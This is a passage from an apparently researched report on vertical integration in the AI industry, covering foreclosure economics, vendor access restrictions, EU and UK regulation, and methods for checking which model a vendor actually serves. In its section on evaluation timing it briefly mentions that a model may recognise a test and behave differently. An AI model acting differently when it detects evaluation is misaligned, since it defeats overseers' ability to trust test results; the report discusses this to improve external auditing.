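| Welfare | 154.2 | 70.3 | 145.4 | 203.4 |

Without learning, the merger doubles quality at first but more than halves it later, because an independent deployer would have switched to the competing model. With strong learning, the independent deployer would have stayed with the established developer anyway, so the merger removes the fee without giving up a better option, and total welfare rises. With these parameters, the merger starts to raise welfare at a k of about 0.18.

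These numbers come from assumptions rather than data on real companies. The model assumes that competing AI models are equally capable, so a deployer switches only because of fees and adaptation costs. If one lab moved ahead, being tied to another would hurt a deployer more than the model implies. The results also depend on how completely the merger shuts out competing models. In an extension, Xu and colleagues let the merged firm use the competing model for some of its work, which raises welfare compared with a complete ban. Whether integrated vendors actually foreclose rivals in this way is a separate question.

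Nobody seems to have measured k for a real AI product. Xu and colleagues suggest giving teams different amounts of experience with one model, then comparing how much work they need to bring that model and a new one up to the same standard. The evidence on coding agents is mixed. Training can tie a small model to a particular harness, but GPT and Claude models have often worked well in other companies' software. If Mike Conover is right that switching costs are very low, then learning is weak, and tying a product to one model is more likely to do harm.

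Cursor is a good case to watch because it built its business on models from several developers, and its owner, SpaceX, now makes Grok. SpaceX could improve both products by designing them together if Cursor's experience mostly helps it work with Grok. But if that experience carries over easily to Claude and GPT, limiting Cursor to Grok would leave its users worse off.

### Altman's change of mind and Garman's case for partners

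"I was always against vertical integration," Altman told a16z in autumn 2025, but he said he had been wrong. He had hoped the economy was efficient enough for each company to do one thing. That had worked in some cases, and he praised Nvidia's chips as something many companies could use, but OpenAI kept having to do more itself. He said that research makes the products possible and infrastructure makes the research possible. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of a16z, said that computing has moved back and forth, and that the general-purpose personal computer followed the single-purpose Wang word processor, but he added that the iPhone is vertically integrated too. Altman agreed and called the iPhone the most incredible product the tech industry had ever made.

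Altman's explanation draws on OpenAI's experience, but he doesn't say which purchases failed or why better contracts couldn't have fixed them. He still planned to rely on other companies rather than own everything. In the same interview, he said OpenAI's infrastructure plans needed support from a large part of the industry, from electricity to model distribution, and that more partnerships were coming.

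In a 2026 Stratechery interview with Altman, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argued for partnering. He said customers should be able to choose the best product, and that AWS does well when a partner's product succeeds on its infrastructure. He expects a few companies to supply infrastructure, more to supply models, and no company to own every application. Partnering suits Amazon, whose own models had lagged behind the leaders. When asked whether Amazon's neutral position was deliberate, Garman said "a little bit on purpose". He also admitted that AWS relies heavily on its own products at the lowest layers, such as storage.

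The two executives were announcing Bedrock Managed Agents, for which OpenAI supplies the models and AWS supplies components for identity, permissions and running the agents. The models run on a mix of GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and customers' data stays inside their AWS environment. Altman said the companies could build things together that customers couldn't reliably assemble from an API, even with a lot of effort. So he and Garman agree that the layers should fit together closely, and the product is evidence that one company doesn't have to own them all. But it was new when they described it, and they gave no results from customers.

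The partnership was also exclusive to AWS, so it widened customers' choice in one way but limited it in another. OpenAI had only just become free to offer its products on clouds other than Microsoft's. Thompson argued that the earlier exclusivity had helped Microsoft's cloud but hurt OpenAI, because many businesses wanted models on the cloud they already used, and Anthropic could reach them there. It therefore also hurt Microsoft as a major shareholder in OpenAI. Under the new terms, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a cap. OpenAI thus gave up income to depend less on one distributor while it was designing a chip to depend less on its suppliers.

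## Does integration shut out rivals?

A company that owns a layer its rivals need can deny it to them or offer it on worse terms. Economists call this foreclosure. It is a risk in AI because the companies that make the leading models also sell coding agents and assistants, and many firms that compete with those products have to buy a model from one of them. Some also reach their users through a competitor's cloud, phone operating system or messaging app.

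Vendors have restricted rivals' access to models several times since 2025, but most restrictions were brief or partial, and the rivals could usually switch to another model. The stronger cases of exclusion involve established routes to users, such as WhatsApp and Android, which are harder to replace.

### How foreclosure works

The simplest way for a vendor to shut out a competing product is to stop selling its model to that product's maker. It can also keep selling the model but give the competitor slower service, lower usage limits or later access to new models than its own product gets.

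Tying can shut out rivals by reducing demand for their products. If a vendor sells its model only with its own harness, a customer who wants the model has no use for another company's harness, however good it is. A discount can have nearly the same effect if the model costs far less inside the vendor's product than outside it.

In a margin squeeze, the vendor keeps supplying the rival, but at a price that makes competing unprofitable. In a hypothetical case, a vendor sells a $200 monthly subscription to its own coding tool. Serving a heavy subscriber costs the vendor $150, but a rival would pay $1,000 for the same usage at the vendor's API prices.

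| Per heavy subscriber, per month (invented figures) | Vendor | Rival using the vendor's API |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription price | $200 | $200 |
| Cost of running the model | $150 | $1,000 |
| Left over for everything else | $50 | −$800 |

The rival loses $800 even if its own software costs nothing to run. It may build coding tools as well as the vendor does, but to match the vendor's price without a loss, it would have to buy tokens for less than a fifth of the API price.

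Real subscriptions are harder to judge because most people don't use the maximum. Suppose one subscriber in ten uses $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices and the other nine use $100 worth each. Their tokens come to $1,900 and the ten subscriptions bring in $2,000, so a rival with the same mix of customers could barely cover its token bill. With two heavy users in ten, the tokens would come to $2,800 and the rival would lose $80 per subscriber. A regulator would therefore need to know how much the vendor's subscribers use on average, which outsiders generally can't see.

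The law on margin squeezes also differs between the EU and the US. The EU's highest court confirmed in the TeliaSonera case in 2011 that a margin squeeze by a dominant firm is an abuse in its own right. The US Supreme Court held in the linkLine case in 2009 that a firm with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals may squeeze them unless its retail price is predatory, which requires a price below cost. The vendor in the example would probably win in the US, because it charges $200 for something that costs it $150.

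### Why a monopolist might leave rivals alone

Scholars associated with the University of Chicago, including Robert Bork and Richard Posner, argued that a monopolist usually gains nothing by shutting out companies whose products are used with its own. Suppose customers would pay $100 a month for a coding agent, which needs one model and one harness. Only one vendor makes a good enough model, and running it costs almost nothing. Several companies sell equally good harnesses at cost, for $10 a month.

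The vendor can charge $90 for the model alone. If it makes customers take its own harness too, it can charge $100 for the pair but has to spend $10 on the harness, so it still earns $90. The vendor already earns the only monopoly profit available by selling the model alone. If outside harnesses improve until the agent is worth $120, the vendor can charge $110 for the model, so it would lose money by driving the harness makers away.

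Michael Whinston showed in 1990 that this argument can fail when the harness has other uses, or when customers could use a second-best model instead. Suppose an independent company spends $50 million a year developing a harness. After running costs, it earns $40 million from people who use the leading model and $30 million from people who use other models. If the leading vendor ties its model to its own harness, the independent company loses the $40 million, can't cover its development costs and closes. The vendor can then sell its harness to users of other models with one fewer competitor. Tying may cost the vendor money at first, so a threat to tie is most credible when the tie is hard to reverse, for example because the vendor built the model and harness to work only with each other.

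In 2002, Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman described another motive for tying, which is to protect the monopolist's main market. A company that starts with a complementary product may later enter that market, and a tie can keep it too small to do so. Cursor began as a coding tool that ran other companies' models, and now belongs to a company that makes its own.

The Chicago argument and these replies assume a vendor with a great deal of market power in models, which no AI company has at present. Whinston's argument also assumes a rival with high fixed costs, so it fits a company with investors and a large payroll better than an open-source harness, which others can keep developing even if it earns nothing.

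### Anthropic's limits on outside tools

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off direct access to Claude models for Windsurf, a coding tool that competed with Claude Code. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the company did so mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said. He also mentioned limited computing capacity. Windsurf's customers could still use Claude Sonnet 4 with their own API keys.

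Capacity alone doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access in particular. The American Bazaar reported that Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access to the Claude 4 models on launch day, while Windsurf did not. Those tools also competed with Claude Code, so OpenAI's expected purchase of Windsurf probably mattered more than Windsurf's product. That purchase fell through in July, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought Windsurf instead. Cognition announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again, about six weeks after losing it.

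By Kaplan's reasoning, Anthropic could also cut off Cursor, now that SpaceX owns it. But Anthropic rents much of its computing from SpaceX, so it has more to lose from such a dispute than it did with Windsurf.

The longer dispute was over flat-rate subscriptions. Outside harnesses such as OpenCode let people run Claude on the subscription they had bought for Anthropic's own products. According to VentureBeat, these tools sent Anthropic's servers headers that identified them as Claude Code. Anthropic blocked them in January 2026. Its engineer Thariq Shihipar said the tools produced unusual traffic without the usage data Anthropic needed for debugging, setting rate limits and support (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Anthropic lifted the account bans caused by the block, and Shihipar pointed developers to the API.

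In February Anthropic wrote the restriction into its consumer terms. The same month, Google restricted the accounts of Gemini subscribers who had connected them to the open-source agent OpenClaw, according to the timeline in *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*.

On 3 April Anthropic announced that subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw and similar tools. Users of these tools would have to pay by the token, through the API or a new "extra usage" system. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code: "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." Cherny said that capacity was limited and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers of its own products and API. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had since joined OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own harness before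 locking out the open-source one. TechDefused reported that Anthropic did not directly answer his accusation.

Anthropic partly reversed the change in May. Subscribers got a separate monthly credit to spend in outside harnesses, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Whether any squeeze remains depends on how much work the credit buys compared with how much the same subscription covers in Claude Code.

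Anthropic had a real capacity problem, because an agent that runs all day can use far more tokens than a person typing. But it could have limited each subscriber's tokens and let them choose the harness. Anthropic might have had a cost reason to favour Claude Code, since a harness that makes poor use of the prompt cache is more expensive to serve. But Endor Labs found that Cursor reused cached input at least as well as Claude Code did, so a price based on uncached tokens would have been fairer than a rule based on who made the tool. Anthropic's rule both saved capacity and favoured its own product, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each of these motivated it.

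The effect on competition is clearer. OpenCode quickly added support for ChatGPT subscriptions after the January block. In May, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex. A monopolist could have made outside harnesses more expensive to use without driving users to another company's model.

### Models held back from the API

A vendor can also shut out rivals by keeping its best model for its own products. *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from Alex Kantrowitz's newsletter Big Technology, makes the commercial case. A lab with a long lead does best by selling its model to everyone at a high markup, as in the Chicago argument. If several labs are level, models earn little and the profit comes from products. A lab with a narrow lead may do best by using its newest model to build products that competitors can't match with older models, especially if it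 expects to compete with its API customers anyway.

The newsletter presents this as a possibility and acknowledges that it would probably destroy a lab's API revenue, which would be awkward before a stock market listing. Altman also rejected the idea, saying of OpenAI's best models, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." Competition between labs weakens the plan too. The newsletter estimates that five to seven labs are near the frontier, so a customer who can't buy one lab's best model can often buy another's that is nearly as good. Holding a model back harms rival products most when that model is far ahead, which is also when selling it would earn the most.

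Short delays already happen. OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex in its own coding products on 15 September 2025 and added it to the API eight days later, which gave Codex a small head start.

Security concerns can lead a vendor to restrict a model for longer. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding exploitable flaws in software. Those organisations included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the restriction didn't shut out Anthropic's largest competitors. Smaller companies that wanted to build security products on the model were at a disadvantage. A safety restriction can therefore affect a start-up in the same way as a commercial one, even if the vendor is sincere about the danger.

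### Meta and WhatsApp

Meta's ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp is the clearest refusal of access so far. Businesses use an API to exchange messages with customers on WhatsApp, and AI companies had used it to offer their assistants there. On 15 October 2025 Meta banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from the API, leaving Meta AI as the only one on WhatsApp. The European Commission, the EU's competition authority, opened an investigation in December. On 4 March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee.

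On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. It provisionally found that Meta appeared to dominate consumer messaging in Europe and that the fee appeared to be equivalent to a ban in practice (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The Commission had issued such an interim order only once before, against Broadcom.

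Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It also argued that AI assistants strained its systems and didn't need WhatsApp. The Commission rejected those arguments in the full decision, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

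Meta could still win. According to a legal analysis summarised by PYMNTS, the case will probably depend on whether rivals need WhatsApp and whether losing it would eliminate effective competition. That would be hard to prove for ChatGPT, which has its own popular app, but easier for an unknown new company. However, the Commission describes WhatsApp's API as infrastructure that Meta developed for other companies and had previously opened to them. This description matters because the EU's highest court ruled in 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, that refusing access to a platform built for outside use can be illegal even if rivals could survive without it.

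### Older platforms and new assistants

Most of the other official action also concerns platforms that were powerful before chatbots existed. On 16 July 2026 the Commission used the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on very large digital platforms, to order Google to give rival assistants equal access to Android features. According to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* (2026), the Commission found that Google restricted rivals' access to important functions and that Gemini was "uniquely placed" to become the leading assistant on phones. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes. The order addresses a form of tying that customers might never notice, in which Google's assistant can do things on the phone that other assistants cannot.

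In 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. In September 2025, he barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome or the Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. He included Gemini to stop Google from using the same contracts to dominate AI assistants. But he let Google keep Chrome and continue to pay for default placement, though he later limited default contracts to one year. Google can therefore still win distribution for Gemini by outbidding others or by having the better model. In January 2026, Apple chose Gemini for a new version of its assistant, Siri.

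Giving users a choice may not be enough to undo such advantages. KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that choice screens, which ask people to pick a provider, had failed to change market conditions in Europe when used alone.

The CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in general search in October 2025, which lets the regulator set rules for the company. The designation covered AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer questions inside search, but not the Gemini assistant, an exclusion the CMA said it would keep under review (CMA, 2025). Two rules followed in June 2026. Under the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), Google must rank ordinary results without discrimination, even inside AI search features. It must also give publishers effective control over how their search content is used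 in generative AI. Without that control, a publisher that depends on search traffic has little power to refuse such use, so Google can get material for its AI on terms that a rival without a search engine could not.

Bundled office software raises the tying problem more directly. In May 2026 the CMA began investigating whether Microsoft's bundling, default settings and limits on interoperability restrict the choices of businesses that use Windows, Word, Teams and, increasingly, Copilot. On 16 October it proposed strategic market status for Microsoft. Microsoft's E7 package, launched alongside an agent built on Anthropic's technology, could make it harder for independent agents to compete, but it also gives Anthropic, which has no office suite, a way to reach Microsoft's customers.

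### Clouds as gatekeepers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure became the first cloud services covered by the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) on 8 December 2026. The law had not covered them before because its usual test includes a threshold of 45 million monthly end users in the EU, and cloud services sell mostly to businesses. The European Commission can also designate a company after an investigation, and it opened two in November 2025.

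In June, the European Commission reached the provisional view that AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). AWS and Azure appeared to keep much of the extra demand for cloud services that AI created. In its final decisions, the Commission found that proprietary technical features made it hard for businesses to leave, and that large investments in AI reinforced this dependence (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*).

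The two companies have six months to comply. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, identifies two provisions likely to matter. One stops a gatekeeper from making it harder to switch between software services available through its platform, and the Commission could use it to unbundle a cloud's own software. The other requires continuous, real-time access to data that a customer wants to move. But few of the law's other provisions were written with clouds in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the DMA suits them. Google Cloud has not been designated; it has about 14 percent of the world market, compared with 28 percent for AWS and 21 percent for Azure.

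In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that the deals could reduce other developers' access to computing and engineers, make it harder for the labs to change clouds, and give the cloud companies confidential information that competitors lacked. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The concern about switching now looks weaker, because OpenAI has won the right to sell through clouds other than Microsoft's and Anthropic runs Claude on several. The concern about information remains, and Anthropic has since warned investors about it.

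None of these decisions requires a model vendor to sell to competing harnesses or to charge them the same price as its own product. Such a rule could also have drawbacks. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) uses a mathematical model in which one AI provider supplies two competing companies that adapt its model for their customers. Policies that increased price competition helped consumers only when computing or data preparation was expensive. Otherwise, lower prices left the companies with too little reason to improve their products. Policies that increased competition on quality always helped consumers. The provider in this model doesn't sell a product of its own, so the results don't show how a regulator should deal with a squeeze. They suggest that forcing prices down can make products worse, and that helping customers compare quality is a safer policy.

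### How much rivalry is left?

A vendor can't easily shut out a rival that can get a similar model elsewhere. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), estimated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A gap this short limits how long a vendor can profit from denying access to a given level of ability. But the estimate rests on an average of benchmark scores, so the gap may be larger on the task a customer cares about. It also leaves out any stronger models that labs haven't released. Even three months can be a long time for a coding company if its competitor's tool has the better model throughout.

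Open models also have many users. *State of AI* (OpenRouter and a16z, December 2025) reports that they account for about a third of the tokens passing through OpenRouter. That figure is a year old and probably overstates their share of the whole market, because people use OpenRouter to choose among models, and the data don't include companies that buy ChatGPT for their staff.

Falling prices are another, less direct sign of competition. Epoch AI calculated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Better chips and software would reduce prices somewhat even under a monopoly, and customers who always want the newest model may not pay less.

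Integrated vendors also compete hard with each other. OpenAI, for example, tried to win over Anthropic's unhappy subscribers. This competition protects people who use coding agents better than it protects companies that make them. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each kept their best prices for their own tools, users could still choose among three good products, but an independent toolmaker would have no closed model to buy on equal terms. Google's restrictions in February 2026 show that more than one vendor may adopt such a policy, although OpenAI took the opposite approach.

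Independent companies therefore have a particular interest in open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by more than 200 companies and organisations, argues that open models create competition among chips, clouds and applications as well as among model developers, and prevent customers from being locked in to one provider. The makers of OpenClaw and OpenCode signed, as did Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, but Anthropic did not. The letter does not commit signatories to releasing models, and Meta signed it after withholding the weights of Muse Spark. Many of the other signatories sell chips or hosting to people who run open models.

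Those models need chips too, so the shortage Lambert described in November makes them a weaker fallback. A toolmaker that loses access to Claude can download Kimi's weights the same day, but if it can't rent enough accelerators to run them, it has no substitute to offer its customers.

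## Can outsiders check what an integrated vendor is running?

A company that buys Claude or GPT sees only the answers that come back from the vendor's servers, so it can't tell which model it is using, as it could if it downloaded Kimi's weights and ran them on its own machines. If the answers get worse, the vendor may have replaced the weights, compressed them to save money, changed an instruction or introduced a fault on one make of chip, or the decline may be chance. Careful outside tests can detect a large change, but they rarely identify the layer responsible. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let a few assessors inside, with much better access. They mostly study whether the models are dangerous, so their work doesn't establish whether paying customers receive the model that the vendor tested.

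### What each outsider can see

The table's last column describes the arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI announced that autumn, which vary by assessor. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point in its training.

| | Customer | Independent researcher | Assessor inside the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Answers to its own requests | Answers to as many tests as the budget allows | Also outputs of unreleased checkpoints |
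| Token probabilities | Only if the API returns them | Same | Depends on the agreed work |
| Reasoning text | Often only a summary | Same | Some transcripts from training and testing |
| System prompt | Whatever the vendor publishes | Same, plus anything the model reveals | Depends on the agreed work |
| Routing | Nothing | Guesses from speed and shifts in the answers | Depends on the agreed work |
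| Weights | Open-weight models only | Open-weight models only | Can run some checkpoints; Anthropic withholds the architecture |
| Logs | Its own | Its own | Monitoring records, but no customer data at Anthropic |
| Hardware | The vendor's word, or attestation if offered | Same | Outside the announced topics |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access, in which an auditor sends requests and reads the outputs, from white-box access, in which the auditor can also examine and alter the weights. Black-box testing can find failures but can't prove there are none. If 1,000 randomly chosen requests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence), or 3,000 failures per million requests.

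White-box access makes the search for bad answers more efficient because an auditor can calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model further, which can bring out an ability that the developer's safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to get related documents, data and internal test results.

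*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it tests the actual system and works on any kind of model. The paper also treats the results as faithful to how the system behaves in practice, which is true only if the vendor handles test requests like all others. A vendor that recognises an auditor's account could send that account's requests to a better model.

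Access to the weights alone is not enough either, because good weights can give bad answers on a faulty server. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, warned that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the harness, the software around it. An auditor of an integrated product therefore needs white-box access to the model, black-box access to the finished service, and a way to confirm that the service runs that model.

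By 2026 the argument was also about timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently outside evaluators often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model covers, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wanted to be an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but its point about internal use holds whoever does the evaluating.

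### Testing for a swapped model

A vendor could save money by quietly serving a cheaper model, or the same model at lower numerical precision. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of detecting such substitutions. Tests that used only the text of the answers did poorly when the provider compressed the model slightly or swapped it for only some requests. Token probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many APIs don't return them.

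Suppose a model answers 80 percent of a customer's test questions correctly. The vendor starts sending one request in five to a cheaper model that gets 65 percent right, so the average falls to 77 percent. The customer wants at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall of this size. Standard statistical tables turn these two requirements into the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. The customer then needs this many questions for each version:

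n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The middle term measures how much the scores vary by chance, and the last is the square of the difference. Because the difference is squared, small changes take far more questions to detect than large ones. Detecting a fall to 70 percent would take about 290 questions per version, while detecting a fall to 79 percent would take more than 25,000.

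Collecting 5,800 answers costs little for short questions, but would cost about $27,000 for agent tasks at the $4.66 per task that GPT-6 Astra cost in the Pi harness. Asking both versions the same questions reduces the number needed, because only the questions on which they disagree provide evidence of a change. If 5 percent of the questions went from right to wrong and 2 percent from wrong to right, about 610 questions would be enough. But the customer must have saved the old version's answers before the change. A customer who repeats the test every week at the 5 percent significance threshold should also expect two or three false alarms a year.

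Accuracy scores discard most of what an answer contains, so researchers have looked for more sensitive measures. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the wording of whole answers with samples from a trusted copy of the model. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test typically caught a range of alterations, including compression, about 77 percent of the time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly requested a single token and tracked the average of the returned probabilities. This method could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, it can't tell an upgrade from a fault, and a vendor can block it by not returning probabilities.

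In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues checked a provider's tokens against a trusted copy of the model that used the same random seed. Their method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It works well on companies that host open-weight models, because anyone can obtain the trusted copy. Customers of closed models can compare new answers only with the vendor's earlier ones, so they can tell that GPT has changed since last month but not whether it matches the model OpenAI described at release.

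### Why identical requests get different answers

These tests would be simpler if a model always gave the same answer to the same request. Most services choose each token partly at random, but answers can differ even when the customer turns this off by asking for the most probable token every time.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the result back to 1,000. Adding another 4 would again leave 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round it to 1,010. Accelerators keep more digits than this, but they perform billions of additions, and the order affects the last digits of the result.

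The order in which the system adds numbers depends on the chip, the kernels and how the serving software splits the work, which in turn depends on how many requests are in the batch. A customer's answer can therefore change because other people were using the service at the same moment. The effect is usually invisible, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change.

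In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, all 1,000 responses matched. In a test on a smaller model, the fixed order increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

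A single changed answer is therefore almost no evidence of a swap, so testers have to compare many answers. Vendors could make checking easier by offering customers a slower service for audits that does its calculations in a fixed order. But the vendor would have to run it on the same machines as ordinary requests, or testers could learn little from a clean result about the service people normally get.

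### Three faults at once

In August and early September 2025, many people complained that Claude's answers had become worse or erratic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes, in unusual detail, three separate but overlapping faults in the company's serving systems. The table adds fix dates from faun.dev.

| Layer | What went wrong | What users saw | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
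| Router | Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers meant for very long prompts | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same person | 4 September; complete on Google's cloud on 16 September and on Amazon's on 18 September |
| Serving configuration | A wrong setting on TPU servers favoured tokens that should almost never appear | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, broken code | 2 September |
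| Compiler | New code for choosing tokens exposed an old bug in the TPU compiler | Badly chosen words | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change by Anthropic on 29 August made it much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests. The router tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so some people got a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

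The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long. Part of the delay is due to the large samples needed to detect a small drop in quality. If misrouting cut a request's chance of a correct answer from 80 to 60 percent, a fault in 0.8 percent of requests would lower the average by only 0.16 percentage points. Detecting that would take nearly a million questions per version. Even in the worst hour, the average would have fallen by only 3.2 points.

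Anthropic gave other reasons. Its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made it hard to find examples. The symptoms also differed between platforms and models, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. The compiler bug was especially confusing because it appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers also had many more combinations to check because Claude ran on three makes of hardware, a difficulty that InfoQ says readers of the postmortem discussed. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), says that the company had identified the causes on 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

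Customers could have found some of this themselves. A short script that searched English answers for Thai characters would have caught the configuration fault. The routing fault was harder to find, but it affected fewer than 0.0004 percent of requests on Google's Vertex AI, so a customer who sent several thousand identical questions to Vertex and to Anthropic's own API at the end of August might have found a difference. That would have suggested the fault was in the servers rather than the weights. Customers could make this comparison only because Anthropic also sells Claude through other companies' clouds. They could not make it if a vendor served its model only from its own machines.

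Nobody outside Anthropic could have found the compiler bug itself, because that required access to the company's code. White-box access to the weights would not have helped with any of the three faults, since the weights were fine.

Some users had suspected Anthropic of lowering quality at busy times to save computing power. Willison (2025) quotes the company's denial that it ever lowers quality because of server load. The detailed account of the faults makes the denial more credible, and the faults are enough to explain the complaints. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word, because deliberately lowering quality under heavy load could produce much the same complaints as a routing fault.

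### Outside hosts make mistakes too

Buying the model and the servers from separate companies doesn't remove the problem. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. The test doesn't establish that those services were worse.

Moonshot found more practical faults among companies that host its Kimi models. In 2025 it published the K2 Vendor Verifier, which sends the same few thousand requests to Moonshot's API and to outside hosts. It compares how often the model calls a tool on each service and counts the calls that break the tool's rules, for example by leaving out a required value. Some hosts behaved almost exactly like Moonshot, while others returned many invalid calls. An agent built on one of the error-prone hosts would have made Kimi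 seem much less capable than it was, and the agent's developer might have blamed the model.

Many of these faults were probably accidents. Moonshot mostly advised hosts to install corrected versions of the serving software, label earlier tool calls in the format Kimi required, and force new calls to follow the tool's rules. An investigation on the blog of vLLM, a serving program, traced some of the failures to a missing marker that should have prompted the model to begin its reply.

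Moonshot had a commercial interest in these results, because the hosts compete with its own API and bad hosts damage Kimi's reputation. It also used that API as the standard, so the test would miss a fault in the API itself. But it published the test along with the results, and anyone with enough accelerators can run the weights and set up a different standard. Open weights make faults more likely in one respect, because dozens of companies have to serve the model correctly, but they also let outsiders find out which companies failed to do so.

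### What hardware attestation can prove

Attestation offers a more direct check than statistics. Instead of judging a model from its answers, the customer gets a signed statement from the chip that identifies the software it has loaded. Details vary, but a typical scheme works like this:

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker puts a secret signing key in the chip. It also issues a certificate that lets others recognise the chip's signature.
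2. When the server starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. The software can do the same for the file of weights. Changing a single bit would change the fingerprint.
3. The customer sends a random number, which prevents the server from reusing an old statement.
4. The chip signs a statement containing the fingerprints, the random number and a fresh encryption key.
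5. The customer checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate, and the fingerprints against a published list of approved software and weights.
6. If everything matches, the customer encrypts the request so that only that machine can read it.

A server needs such statements from both its ordinary processor and its accelerators. Nvidia's GPUs have supported this since the Hopper generation. Apple built a similar system for its Private Cloud Compute service, announced in 2024. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect, and its devices will not send data to a server whose software is missing from the public list.

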